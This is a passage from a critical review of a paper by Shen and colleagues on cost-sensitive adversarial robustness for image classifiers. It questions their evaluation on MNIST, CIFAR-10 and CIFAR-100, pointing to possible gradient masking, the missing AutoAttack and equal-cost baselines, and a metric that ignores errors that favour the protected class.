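On MNIST, the best method gained 43 points under PGD but only 13 under Carlini–Wagner, which suggests that much of the PGD gain comes from misleading gradients. On CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner reduced accuracy to zero for every network and class. Shen and colleagues accept that the weight pattern may obscure gradients, though they wrongly describe Carlini–Wagner as gradient-free. The zeros are hard to interpret because the standard version of this attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change to the image. Shen and colleagues say all their attacks stayed within the budget, but they don't report the sizes of the changes. If the attacks did stay within the budget, none of these networks has any robustness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

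The results for CIFAR-100 were worse. With a ResNet-18 and three protected classes, no method kept more than 2.5% accuracy under PGD. Shen and colleagues call the improvement insignificant and suggest that their penalty can't control the weights of a deep network.

By current standards, Shen and colleagues' tests leave out too much to support a claim of robustness. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes AutoAttack as the standard benchmark, and *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) runs it at four budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Shen and colleagues used six attacks, all gradient-based, and report only one budget each for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their results tables also omit adversarial training with equal costs, so readers cannot tell how much of CSA's 46.3% comes from the cost matrix.

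The tables also do not show how often images from other classes are misclassified as the protected class, although the matrix gives that error a cost of 10 too. If "cat" were the protected class on CIFAR-10, a network that always answered "cat" would score 100% on the measure the tables report. Its average cost under the matrix would be 9.0, compared with 1.8 for a network that always answered "dog".
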